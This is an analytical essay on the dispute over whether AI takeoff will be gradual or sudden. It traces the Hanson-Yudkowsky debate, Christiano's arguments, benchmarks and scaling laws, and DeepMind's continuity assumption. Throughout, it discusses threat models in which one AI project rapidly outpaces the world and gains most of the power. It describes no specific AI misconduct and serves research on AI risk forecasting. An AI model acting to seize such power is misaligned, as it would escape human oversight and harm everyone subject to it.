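# Machine-learning training and the expectation of smooth AI progress

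## The dispute over sudden or gradual AI progress, and who joined it when

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who study the risks of advanced AI have long disagreed about whether it will be gradual or sudden. Some expect AI to improve step by step, so that every powerful system follows a slightly weaker one that the world has already had to deal with. Others expect one project to cross a threshold and leave everyone else behind, giving the world little chance to practice on weaker systems first.

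Mathematicians, philosophers and members of the rationalist community, an online circle devoted to clearer reasoning, began the argument. From about 2015 they were joined by researchers trained in machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program acquires its abilities from examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes down. The gradual view gained ground over the same years. One hypothesis is that these researchers helped cause the shift, because building learning systems had led them to expect smooth progress. Several facts about who held which view, and when, fit poorly with that hypothesis.

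A good deal of practical planning depends on which view is right. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes both scenarios. If progress is gradual, AI's importance becomes obvious before the danger is acute. People can experiment on systems slightly below human level, governments have time to respond, and competition among many firms and states determines the outcome. If progress is sudden, powerful AI appears while the conventional view is still that it is decades away. Researchers must have worked out how to control it beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever has the first such system holds most of the power.

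### Speed and continuity

How long a takeoff lasts and whether it skips any steps are separate questions, but the usual vocabulary has made them easy to confuse. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, summarises his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days).

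Paul Christiano, a computer scientist and the best-known defender of the gradual view, instead defined a slow takeoff in economic terms, as one in which world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, so growth in this "slow" takeoff would be faster than any in economic history. In a fast takeoff, a small group's AI becomes overwhelmingly capable before weaker AI has transformed the world.

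Progress is continuous, however fast it is, if each level of ability follows one that is only slightly lower. A discontinuity, by contrast, is an advance far above the past trend. Researchers measure its size by how long the same advance would have taken at the old pace, so a machine that improves on earlier ones by ten years' worth of progress is a ten-year discontinuity.

Progress can be continuous and still very fast. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built a model in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, also on Astral Codex Ten, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where points a millimetre apart are close in height but the slope is still dangerously steep to ski down.

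*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, uses arithmetic to show that a very small difference can decide whether a takeoff counts as slow under Christiano's definition. In its example, AI can replace human workers perfectly, total output is human output plus AI output, human output stays at 100, and AI output triples every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
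|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling runs from year 4 to year 5. In the four years before it, output rises from 101.2 to 200, slightly less than double, and a little ordinary growth in the human part, which the table leaves out, makes up the difference. The example therefore narrowly counts as a slow takeoff. If AI output grew somewhat faster, it would count as a fast one, though the curve would still have no jump. The commenter who gave the example, writing as the person who had proposed the four-year test, had once put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30 per cent and now put it at 40 to 50. Almost all of that was on paths close to the boundary. The chance given to very abrupt scenarios had fallen below 10 per cent.

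The word "slow" is also misleading. *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, a 2024 LessWrong post, points out that a smooth takeoff may well reach superhuman AI earlier than a sharp one, because AI starts contributing to its own development sooner. The post proposes "smooth" and "sharp" as replacements, and commenters suggest many others, but none has become standard.

### From Good to *Superintelligence*

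I. J. Good, a British mathematician with research posts at Trinity College, Oxford and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, supplied the founding argument in 1965. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints the passage. Good imagines an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design a better one, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The argument starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone, so it leaves open what the world looks like in the years just before, which is the subject of much of the later dispute.

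Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used Good's paragraph as the starting point for a 2013 technical report. By then he had been arguing the matter for years with the economist Robin Hanson. Their main exchange took place on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves its own capabilities very quickly.

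Hanson opened by asking what would convince a venture capitalist to believe the pitch of an imaginary company, UberTool. The company plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. The next day Hanson offered a real case. Douglas Engelbart had proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The project was about as good a candidate for UberTool as history provides, but Engelbart lost most of the funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed without dominating any industry. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights besides the few big ones, and that small insights accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

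Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too loose. The important factor, which he called recursivity, was how quickly a competitor's output improved the competitor itself, and by that measure human brains had done what Engelbart's team could not. Yudkowsky thought reaching superintelligence might take anywhere from a few hours to a few years. Hanson expected a spread of inventions over decades or longer, and thought the first human-like AIs would be human brains copied into software. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* observes that this last idea has aged badly, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. But the gradual view was already part of the debate in 2008, and the examples of an imaginary tool company and Engelbart, the inventor of the mouse, had nothing to do with machine learning.

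The two debated in person in 2011. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* then brought the subject to a much larger audience. The circle of participants was still small, and Hanson was a research associate at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

### The arrivals of 2015 and 2016

OpenAI opened in December 2015, and Open Philanthropy became active in the field around the same time. *What just happened?*, a critical insider's history by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes a "partial paradigm shift" in this period toward more pragmatic and experimental work. An early step was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that turned worries about AI accidents into problems researchers could study on existing learning systems. Its lead author, Dario Amodei, was new to the field. That same year, Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley.

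Amodei's co-authors were Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. Schulman had been at OpenAI from the beginning and worked mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Christiano was not a newcomer to the dispute. According to *What just happened?*, he had been active on LessWrong since 2010, was doing serious research on AI risk by 2013, and had helped write several papers in MIRI's mathematical style. Amodei was not entirely new to these questions either, having discussed them with Yudkowsky in 2014.

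Machine-learning researchers also disagreed about where AI was going. *What just happened?* recalls a 2019 talk at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in which Jan Leike argued to the safety team that very powerful AI might be about six years away, because existing methods improved so well with more computing power. Almost nobody at the laboratory agreed, apart from Shane Legg. This is one person's memory, and it concerns when powerful AI would arrive more than whether progress would be sudden or gradual. Still, most of the laboratory's researchers apparently did not draw the same lesson from their machine-learning training as a few of their colleagues did.

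In *Takeoff speeds*, published in February 2018, Christiano judged a continuous acceleration more likely than a breakthrough within a small group, chiefly because somebody usually builds a worse version of a thing first. He still gave fast takeoff about one chance in three. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* describes the essay as reviving some of Hanson's old arguments and adding new ones, and describes Christiano as Hanson's successor. In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay live in an online chat, and a conversation between him and Christiano followed. Although the exchange was heated, both thought that progress would be extremely rapid once AI had passed human level, and they disagreed about what would come before.

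By the time of Davidson's model, each side of the disagreement was associated with an organization. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a school at Open Philanthropy that expected a gradual takeoff with many actors, which humanity might survive, and one at MIRI that expected a sudden and catastrophic takeoff with a single winner. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaking foundation, and neither organization is a machine-learning laboratory.

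### What the main figures studied

Neither of the two people who began the public debate fits a simple division by training. Yudkowsky is self-taught and never attended college, according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Hanson is an economist, but his university page lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy from the University of Chicago, a Caltech doctorate in social science, and nine years as a research programmer for Lockheed and NASA.

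Steinhardt has much of the newcomer's profile, including a Stanford doctorate in machine learning under Percy Liang and many papers at the field's main conferences. But the same page also lists teaching at the Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition, a rationalist program, and part-time consulting for Open Philanthropy.

Christiano's training is the hardest to classify, and his case matters most. According to NIST (2024), the US standards agency that hired him to work on AI safety, he has a mathematics degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a computer science doctorate from Berkeley. On his own website, Christiano says he did the doctorate in Berkeley's "theory group". MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, gives the subject in its profile *Paul Christiano* as statistical learning theory, which sounds much closer to machine learning.

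Christiano's thesis, *Manipulation-resistant online learning*, shows how both descriptions can be true. It studies a learner that makes a series of decisions and receives a penalty after each one. The aim is to keep the total penalty nearly as low as that of the best fixed strategy chosen with hindsight, even when some of the users who supply the data are trying to manipulate the result. This is mathematics that yields guarantees about learning algorithms, and a student can do it without training a large neural network. "Theoretical computer scientist" therefore seems the fairer label for his education.

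Christiano's career is more mixed. Among the papers he lists for 2017, one, with Benya Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor, lays a foundation for game theory in the style of the earlier entrants to the dispute. Another, with Leike, Legg, Amodei and others, trains neural networks from human preferences, and it appeared the year before "Takeoff speeds". The leading gradualist therefore had a theorist's education, several years among the rationalists, and some recent practical experience of machine learning, and any of the three might have shaped the essay.

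### The hypothesis as a chain of four links

The claim that machine-learning training helped to spread the expectation of smooth progress has four parts:

1. People with that training arrived in numbers.
2. The training gave them evidence and habits of mind that others lacked.
3. That evidence and those habits led them to expect continuity.
4. Their arrival moved the view of the field as a whole.

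The argument holds only if all four claims are true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 41 per cent.

If many people trained in machine-learning research entered the field, staff pages and author lists should show their share rising after 2015. *What just happened?* gives names and a rough date, which is enough to show that such people came. A headcount would have to compare their number with that of the people already in the field, and would need a rule for classifying people like Steinhardt and Christiano.

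Any distinctive evidence that machine-learning researchers had would come from training models. A training run repeatedly adjusts a system's internal numbers to reduce a single score, the loss. For a language model, the loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one, averaged over a large amount of text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one eighth gives 2.08. Researchers also compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Somebody who trains models sees hundreds of loss curves and benchmark scores, while a philosopher in 2015 might have seen none. If this experience shaped researchers' expectations, they should mention it when they explain them. If they instead cite the steam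 engine and the growth of world output, as an economist would, then their experience with training models is probably not the source.

The experience matters only if it also changed their prior, the expectation a person has about a question before weighing new evidence. If it did, surveys should find machine-learning researchers more inclined to expect continuity than others who entered the field in the same year and work for the same sort of employer. People who retrained in machine learning halfway through a career would be even better evidence, if somebody had recorded their views before and after. Without such records, a difference between the groups could instead arise because people's beliefs influenced which training they chose. Anyone who already believes that powerful AI will develop gradually from present systems has a good reason to study those systems, while anyone who expects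 a sudden break has a reason to stay with theory.

The field's average view can shift without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a field has 100 people, 30 of whom expect gradual progress, and 200 newcomers join, 120 of whom expect it. The share rises from 30 to 50 per cent. If the shift happened this way, there would be a gap between old and new members that persists over the years. If newcomers persuaded earlier entrants, some of those entrants would have changed their views and would name a newcomer or a newcomer's argument as the cause. A third possibility is that the AI systems of those years impressed everyone alike, in which case opinion should have moved about as much among people who had little contact with the newcomers. *What just happened?* offers some direct testimony about persuasion, but this supports the hypothesis less than one might expect. The paper names Christiano's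 public writings as the main arguments that changed the community's outlook, and Christiano had been a member since 2010.

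## The case that machine-learning practice teaches gradual progress

Doctoral students in machine learning spend years watching measured performance improve by small amounts. These gains are public, and most come from changing one part of a system that already worked. If AI as a whole advances this way, that experience is good evidence, and people trained in the field are right to expect continuous progress.

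### Benchmarks and small gains

Machine learning's practice of measuring progress by scores grew out of a funding crisis. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and American funders largely lost interest until the mid-1980s. Koch and Peterson (2024) use interviews and archives to trace what happened next in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposed that teams compete for a grant by trying to get the highest score on a dataset none of them had seen. All the teams would have to share their methods. At the first contest, in 1987, a statistical speech recogniser narrowly beat one built from hand-written rules, to general surprise. The next year the statistical approach won by a clear margin.

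The format, formally called the common task framework, spread to other problems. David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, called it part of the "secret sauce" of machine learning in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017). The framework requires public training examples, a group of competitors, and a referee who scores each entry on test data the competitors cannot see. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adds a public leaderboard to the definition and gives MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as an example. A program learns from one part of the collection and is scored on the share of the rest that it reads correctly.

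Donoho also reports the linguist Mark Liberman's conclusion, from decades of such contests, that error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year toward a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data. Liberman also concluded that progress usually comes from many small improvements, and that a change of 1 per cent can be worth celebrating. At 10 per cent a year, for example, an error rate of 20 per cent would fall to 18, then 16.2, then 14.6, and would take six or seven years to halve.

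A student's daily work follows the same pattern. *Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) describes academic research in the field as fetching others' shared data, code and scores, modifying something, and sharing the result. Rerunning another team's experiment can take minutes. The resulting paper typically has a table with the new method's score in bold, next to that of the baseline, the existing method it has to beat. According to Koch and Peterson, a top benchmark score gradually replaced theoretical novelty as what a paper needed to get into the main conferences.

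Donoho nearly states the hypothesis. He says the field produces a steady flow of innovations, and that outsiders who notice the flow suspect a mysterious superpower has emerged somewhere in AI. He also thinks the pattern has little to do with neural networks in particular. Over several decades, competitions brought the recognition of faces, fingerprints, voices and text from poor performance to human level while the underlying methods kept changing. This is important support for the gradual view, because a pattern that has survived several changes of method is more likely to survive the next one. But Donoho was arguing for sharing data and code, and he offers the contrast between insiders and outsiders as an opinion.

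Leaderboards can also show jumps, as they did in the most famous leaderboard result in the field's history. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet entered the ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs, and beat every rival's error rate by more than ten percentage points. On a leaderboard where the error had been falling by a tenth each year, going from 26 to 16 per cent would amount to between four and five years of progress in one step. Yet Koch and Peterson point out that AlexNet's design was nearly identical to that of a network from 1989. Its builders had found a way to train it on graphics cards, which let them go from about 10,000 adjustable numbers to 60 million. Research on neural networks grew rapidly the following year. Students who arrived after 2012 could conclude from AlexNet either that progress comes in jumps or that it builds gradually on old ideas.

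Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, suggests how the routine of training and testing might shape what researchers expect. Liberman had noticed that people who at first resented being ranked by their funders soon began testing their own systems as often as they could, and he compared the cycle to an addictive gambling game. Campolo argues that benchmarks also encourage extrapolation. When systems approach the top of one benchmark, researchers design a harder one with more room for improvement, so the field sees an orderly series of records and comes to expect more. He offers this as a hypothesis for others to study. It is plausible, but his account includes no measurements of what researchers expect.

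### Scaling laws

Leaderboards record what many competing teams achieve with different methods. A scaling law describes something more controlled, namely what happens to the loss when researchers train the same kind of system with more computing power, more data, or more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form:

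L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

C can stand for any of the three resources, but here it means computing power. L(C) is the loss that a model reaches with computing power C. L∞ is the loss that would remain however much computing power was used, because even a perfect model cannot predict with certainty which of several sensible words a writer will choose next. The remainder, A × C^(−α), is the reducible loss. A sets the height of its curve, and α sets how quickly the curve falls as C grows.

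If α is 0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, a cut of about 11 per cent. Each further tenfold increase removes about 11 per cent of what is left. The table starts with a reducible loss of 1 and a floor of 1.7, both chosen for illustration.

| Computing power | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.700 |
| 10 | 0.891 | 2.591 |
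| 100 | 0.794 | 2.494 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 2.408 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.501 | 2.201 |

The gains are regular, but halving the reducible loss takes about a million times the computing power. Plotted against computing power with logarithmic scales on both axes, the reducible loss forms a straight line, so somebody who has trained a few small models can extend the line to estimate the loss of a much larger one. Liberman's yearly percentage follows the same pattern. If a field's computing power grew tenfold every year and nothing else changed, the reducible loss would fall by 11 per cent each year under a law with this exponent.

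*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) measured how error falls as training data grows and found a power law, a curve of the kind just described, in every domain it tested. Better network designs lowered the curve but did not make it steeper. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (September 2019) lists several earlier findings of the same sort, but says that none of them let a researcher predict the error of a particular model at a particular size. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020) reported precise power laws for language models in model size, data and computing power, and also in training time, so the curve a student watches during a single run tends to fall smoothly too. Later that year, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* extended the pattern to models of images and video.

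Textbooks still teach the 2020 laws. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives their exponents as about 0.076 for model size and 0.095 for data. Ten times the parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 16 per cent, and ten times the data cuts it by about 20 per cent, provided nothing else is in short supply. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local empirical model and warns against reading it as a universal theorem, because slopes differ from one experimental setting to another. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) tries to explain why the laws hold, starting from the hypothesis that uncertainty about the next piece of text falls as a power law as a reader sees more of what came before. If that explanation is correct, some of the smoothness comes from the language that the models learn from, and a different pattern would be less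 surprising where the data has a different structure.

For forecasting AI, the most important limit of a scaling law is that it describes only one recipe. A new method can change A, and because α is so small, a modest change in A has the same effect as a large increase in computing power. With α at 0.05, an idea that lowers the reducible loss by 1 per cent has the same effect as 22 per cent more computing power. An idea that lowered it by 30 per cent would have the same effect as about 1,250 times as much computing power. The formula does not rule out an idea of that size. The reason to doubt that one will arrive is that past improvements have mostly been small, and the evidence for that comes from the leaderboards.

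Because the loss is an average, it can also fall smoothly while some particular skill arrives quite suddenly, as happens with emergent abilities.

### Two interviews from August 2019

In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed a few researchers who were relatively optimistic about advanced AI. Two of them, Adam Gleave and Rohin Shah, were doctoral students at CHAI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley.

Gleave's answer is close to what the hypothesis predicts. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), he says that the case for a discontinuity mostly depends on a sudden insight. He thought AI was instead advancing through "lots of bags of tricks and a lot of compute". He did not expect a sudden increase in computing power either, because rich organisations were already spending billions of dollars on it. He did allow that if funding collapsed for some years while hardware kept improving, progress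 might jump when the money came back.

Gleave was talking about jumps in progress much more than about speed. He leaned toward a slow takeoff but found a fast one plausible, and he described a fast takeoff as one where the economy doubles in six months before it has doubled in 24 months.

He also conceded that practice had shown him jumps as well as smooth progress. The strongest case for discontinuities, he said, comes from the ones researchers see while training systems, and a single technique sometimes opens up a whole new class of problems. He discounted the jumps during training because somebody will already have trained another system that is almost as capable. Christiano had made much the same argument a year earlier, that a worse version usually comes first. How well this argument works depends on how much developers scale up between systems. If each new model uses twice the computing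 power of the last, developers will have a similar earlier model to learn from, but they may not if it uses a hundred times as much.

Shah had spoken to AI Impacts three weeks earlier. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he put the chance that AI will not cause human extinction, even without extra effort from the people then worried about it, at roughly 90 per cent. His biggest reason was that he expected AI to develop gradually, so systems would fail in small ways before they could fail catastrophically, and researchers would learn from the failures. If AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he thought the chance of doom was perhaps 70 per cent, though he had little confidence in that figure. Like Gleave, he distinguished gradual progress from slow progress. He imagined an AI twice as capable as a human, then one three times as capable, then four, without committing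 to how many months each step would take.

Much of this case rests on how people behave. Shah argued that researchers would fix problems properly, and pointed to the large amount of work on fairness that began after somebody noticed that AI systems were treating people unfairly. In his summary of the interviews for the Alignment Newsletter, he wrote that most of his optimism came from "outside view" considerations, meaning general expectations about how such problems tend to go. He also said that progress could look uneven, because a few underlying abilities may matter for almost every task. Once AI reaches human level on those, the number of tasks on which it beats people could rise abruptly.

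Asya Bergal, who took part in both interviews, also noticed that many of the reasons she heard across the series did not draw on technical knowledge, although most of the people giving them were technical researchers. One of her examples was the claim that AI advances through many small things rather than a sudden insight, which is Gleave's main argument. She thought economists or sociologists might be better placed to judge that claim.

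A fair reply is that people who have spent years producing results in a field know at first hand how those results come about, whether or not that counts as technical knowledge. But an outsider can learn a lot of this by reading the field's history, and the interviewees who agreed included an outsider, Robin Hanson, the economist who had argued for gradual progress in 2008. All five interviewees seemed to expect no discontinuity, but AI Impacts had picked them for their optimism, which often rested on that expectation. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of what machine-learning researchers in general believed.

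Both students spoke in August 2019, five months before the language-model scaling laws appeared, so their expectation cannot have come from those laws. The 2017 study was available, but Gleave based the argument about tricks and computing power on the field's history. For people who joined the debate before 2020, the relevant experience would have to be benchmarks and ordinary research. Scaling laws could have strengthened the belief later, or spread it to others.

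### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

Six years later, Shah was the lead author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making very capable AI safe. One of the assumptions on which the plan depends is "approximate continuity", which means that general AI capabilities will improve fairly smoothly and predictably, without large jumps, as computing power, research effort and data increase. The assumption does not extend to calendar time. If AI systems take over much of the research, the effort going into AI could multiply within months, and capabilities could rise sharply over those months while still improving smoothly relative to effort.

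The assumption lets the plan cover only the next few steps in capability and leave much more powerful AI until later. Without it, developers would have to protect against almost any level of capability appearing at any time, which the authors consider economically infeasible.

They accept some surprises. A model may improve suddenly at a task, as long as it does not go from hopeless to reliable in one step, because the harms that worry them most require an AI to carry out complex plans reliably. Surprises must also be rare enough for developers to deal with each one with reasonable effort. Finally, the surprises must be confined to narrow abilities, since a system that suddenly excels at one thing will usually be held back by the other abilities that a real task requires.

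The first of the paper's four grounds is that large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working hard to improve. The authors support this with a historical search by AI Impacts. They explain the rarity by how research divides into subproblems. When a system needs all of its parts, solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks. When one part can replace another, total progress is the sum of many contributions, and their ups and downs partly cancel. For example, if a hundred teams contribute equally and independently, the total varies only a tenth as much, relative to its size, as one team's contribution.

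The second ground is that scores on broad benchmarks have been fairly predictable. One study predicted a model's average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's computing power. Another found that a single underlying factor in benchmark scores rose smoothly while computing power grew 100,000-fold. A third, which extrapolated aggregate scores across a tenfold increase in computing power, was off by up to 20 percentage points, so a forecast of 50 per cent could mean anything from 30 to 70. A developer could learn from such a forecast that an ability is coming, but not which model will have it.

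Third, jumps on individual tasks happen but seldom take a model from chance to above 90 per cent. Fourth, specific stories about how a future jump might occur seem unlikely to the authors, who draw on surveys of the arguments by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and by Christiano. They take threshold effects most seriously, such as the possibility that some minimum of coherent reasoning might unlock many abilities at once.

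This is the most careful statement of the gradual view from inside a leading AI company, and only about half of its support comes from machine learning. The second and third grounds depend on measurements from training and testing models. An economist could have written the first, and the fourth relies on arguments that were circulating among people interested in AI risk by 2018.

The authors also describe two ways the assumption could fail. A new way of training models would probably follow its own scaling law, but it might start well ahead of the old one. They consider this unlikely but do not rule it out. Someone outside the company might also discover a cheap way to get much more out of models already in public use, which would give many people access to capabilities that no developer had tested.

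### What practitioners do not see

A benchmark is useful only while it can distinguish between systems. Researchers move to a harder one once the best systems score close to 100 per cent, and they rarely build a leaderboard around a task on which every system scores close to zero. Practitioners therefore mostly see scores in the middle of the range. If a new system goes from 60 per cent to 99, the benchmark cannot show how well it would do on harder questions. There may also be no earlier scores to show how suddenly systems began to succeed at a task that was hopeless the year before.

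Luck can also make a leaderboard look smoother than the progress behind it, because the top score never falls. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that the field should value ideas above scores, notes that random variation between training runs can exceed the gains that papers report. If every team entered an identical system, and chance moved the scores around their average with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the best of 10 entries would on average be about 0.8 points above the true level, the best of 100 about 1.25, and the best of 1,000 about 1.6. The leaderboard would show slow, steady improvement although no system had improved. Practitioners have made this more likely by putting test sets online, against the advice of statisticians. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, popular test sets attract millions of downloads and evaluations. Luck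 of this kind can explain gains of a fraction of a point, but not how programs went from misreading speech to transcribing it well.

The incentives Koch and Peterson describe are a more serious problem. When a researcher's standing depends on having the top score, the safest choice is to make a small change to the best existing method. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticisms of benchmarking, repeats the point and links it to the decline of several rival methods after about 2014. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power guarantees at least some improvement, whereas intellectual breakthroughs are unpredictable. If most researchers attempt small steps, most published steps will be small, even if larger ones were possible.

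This weakens the inference about what is possible in AI more than it weakens a forecast of what will happen. Researchers who face the same incentives next year will probably keep taking small steps. But that forecast depends on careers and budgets staying as they are, not on anything about intelligence. A laboratory that rewarded large gambles, or that had AI systems to try thousands of unusual ideas cheaply, would not have the same reason to take small steps.

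Unsuccessful experiments mostly go unpublished, so progress looks more orderly in the literature than it feels to practitioners. Koch and Peterson write that getting a large network to work can take thousands of false starts. A student who has been through some of them has learned that changes that should help often don't, which may teach caution about how far current methods will go.

Gleave called discontinuities extremely unlikely, but in the same interview he gave only a 10 to 20 per cent chance that small variations on the techniques of 2019 would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities across the board. Shah put the chance at about 30 per cent. Gleave mentioned that systems had poor memory, struggled to carry skills from one task to another, and needed enormous amounts of data. He thought deep learning had slowed since 2012 and 2013, and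 he observed that AI had already been through many fashions. François Chollet, a deep-learning engineer whom Koch and Peterson interviewed, said that the cost of training runs had risen from one million dollars to a hundred million, while the models had become perhaps twice as good. A scaling law predicts both the reliable improvement that impresses optimists and the diminishing returns that Chollet complained about.

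A researcher can expect no jumps and still doubt that present methods will be enough, but the two opinions are in slight tension. Gleave thought there was about an even chance that AGI would need something radically different, and a radically different method would start a new curve that the old curves do little to predict. To expect continuity across such a change, a researcher has to rely on the longer record of method changes, which includes AlexNet as well as contests like DARPA's, where errors kept falling at a similar rate after one method replaced another.

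## Why earlier entrants expected sudden jumps

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI doubted that the small yearly improvements in many technologies were good evidence about general intelligence. They based their arguments on human evolution, the history of science, and what a very capable mind would be like. None of these arguments requires experience training models, and Yudkowsky had published the first two by 2008, four years before AlexNet.

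### Humans and chimpanzees

The best-known argument starts from the small biological difference between people and their nearest relatives. The two lineages separated only a few million years ago. Brain volume in the human line roughly tripled over about three million years, according to Schoenemann, who cites estimates from more than 150 fossil specimens. Yet humans have travelled to the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing remotely similar. Yudkowsky developed the argument at length in a commentary on Christiano's "Takeoff speeds", which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published along with the conversation that followed. It has four steps:

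1. Natural selection adds genes a few at a time and keeps those that help an animal to survive and reproduce.
2. In a short time, by evolutionary standards, it turned an ape into a human without rebuilding the brain from scratch.
3. It was selecting for skills such as chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, but the resulting brain could also master metallurgy and nuclear physics.
4. Some small changes to a mind therefore open up many fields at once, and AI developers might come across one.

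Yudkowsky had first told this as a story in *Surprised by Brains*, a post from November 2008. Two observers who have watched the whole history of the universe, but have never seen an intelligence, argue about the first humans. The sceptic points out that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of the human genome, and infers that they will be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. The believer cannot say exactly why this is wrong, but suggests, among other possibilities, that "a single missing gear" might separate walking from flying. When a reader objected that this was only a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed, and said the debate would have been over if it had proved anything. He meant the story to stop people from dismissing an outcome because it sounds absurd.

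The argument's single case is enough to refute the rule that small changes in design always bring small changes in ability, but it does not show how common exceptions are. Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that the sample size was one and that evolution works very differently from human thought.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, also took the same case as evidence against steeply diminishing returns. If each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, the later stages of human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky called this summary incredibly oversimplified.

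Christiano considered the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff, and answered that evolution was not optimising chimpanzees for technology. A process can improve steadily at what it selects for while everything else changes abruptly. But AI developers want useful systems and will make the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee as useful as they can, so usefulness should rise much more smoothly than it did in evolution. Rohin Shah defended this reply with the example of a physics student who picks up abstract algebra very quickly once a relativity problem requires it. The student's algebra seems to jump only because the student had been working on something else.

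Yudkowsky granted that optimising for general ability should change the curve somewhat. But he objected that Christiano had given a reason why the old curve might not apply without offering a new one, and had then returned to smoothness as the default. Whatever evolution was selecting for, it found an easy route to general intelligence, so such a route exists.

Richard Ngo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, responded in more detail in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He split Christiano's reply into two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, so evolution missed an opportunity. The second is that people will keep pursuing every simple and powerful change to their AI systems. Ngo gave the first claim about a 50 per cent chance of being true and the second about 30 per cent.

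Ngo suggests, against the first claim, that culture may be nearly useless until other skills are in place. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p. A chain of learners has 1/(1 − p) links on average, counting the one that fails. Raising p from 90 to 95 per cent increases the average length from 10 links to 20, and raising it to 99 per cent gives 100. Steady improvement in copying would therefore produce a sharp rise in what a group can preserve, even if evolution had been selecting for culture all along.

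Ngo counters the second by recalling that AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. Developers also cannot always optimise for what they want. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to predict text and hoped that more general skills would follow. Developers are then in a position rather like evolution's, because the abilities they care about arise as by-products. Even so, Ngo moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff.

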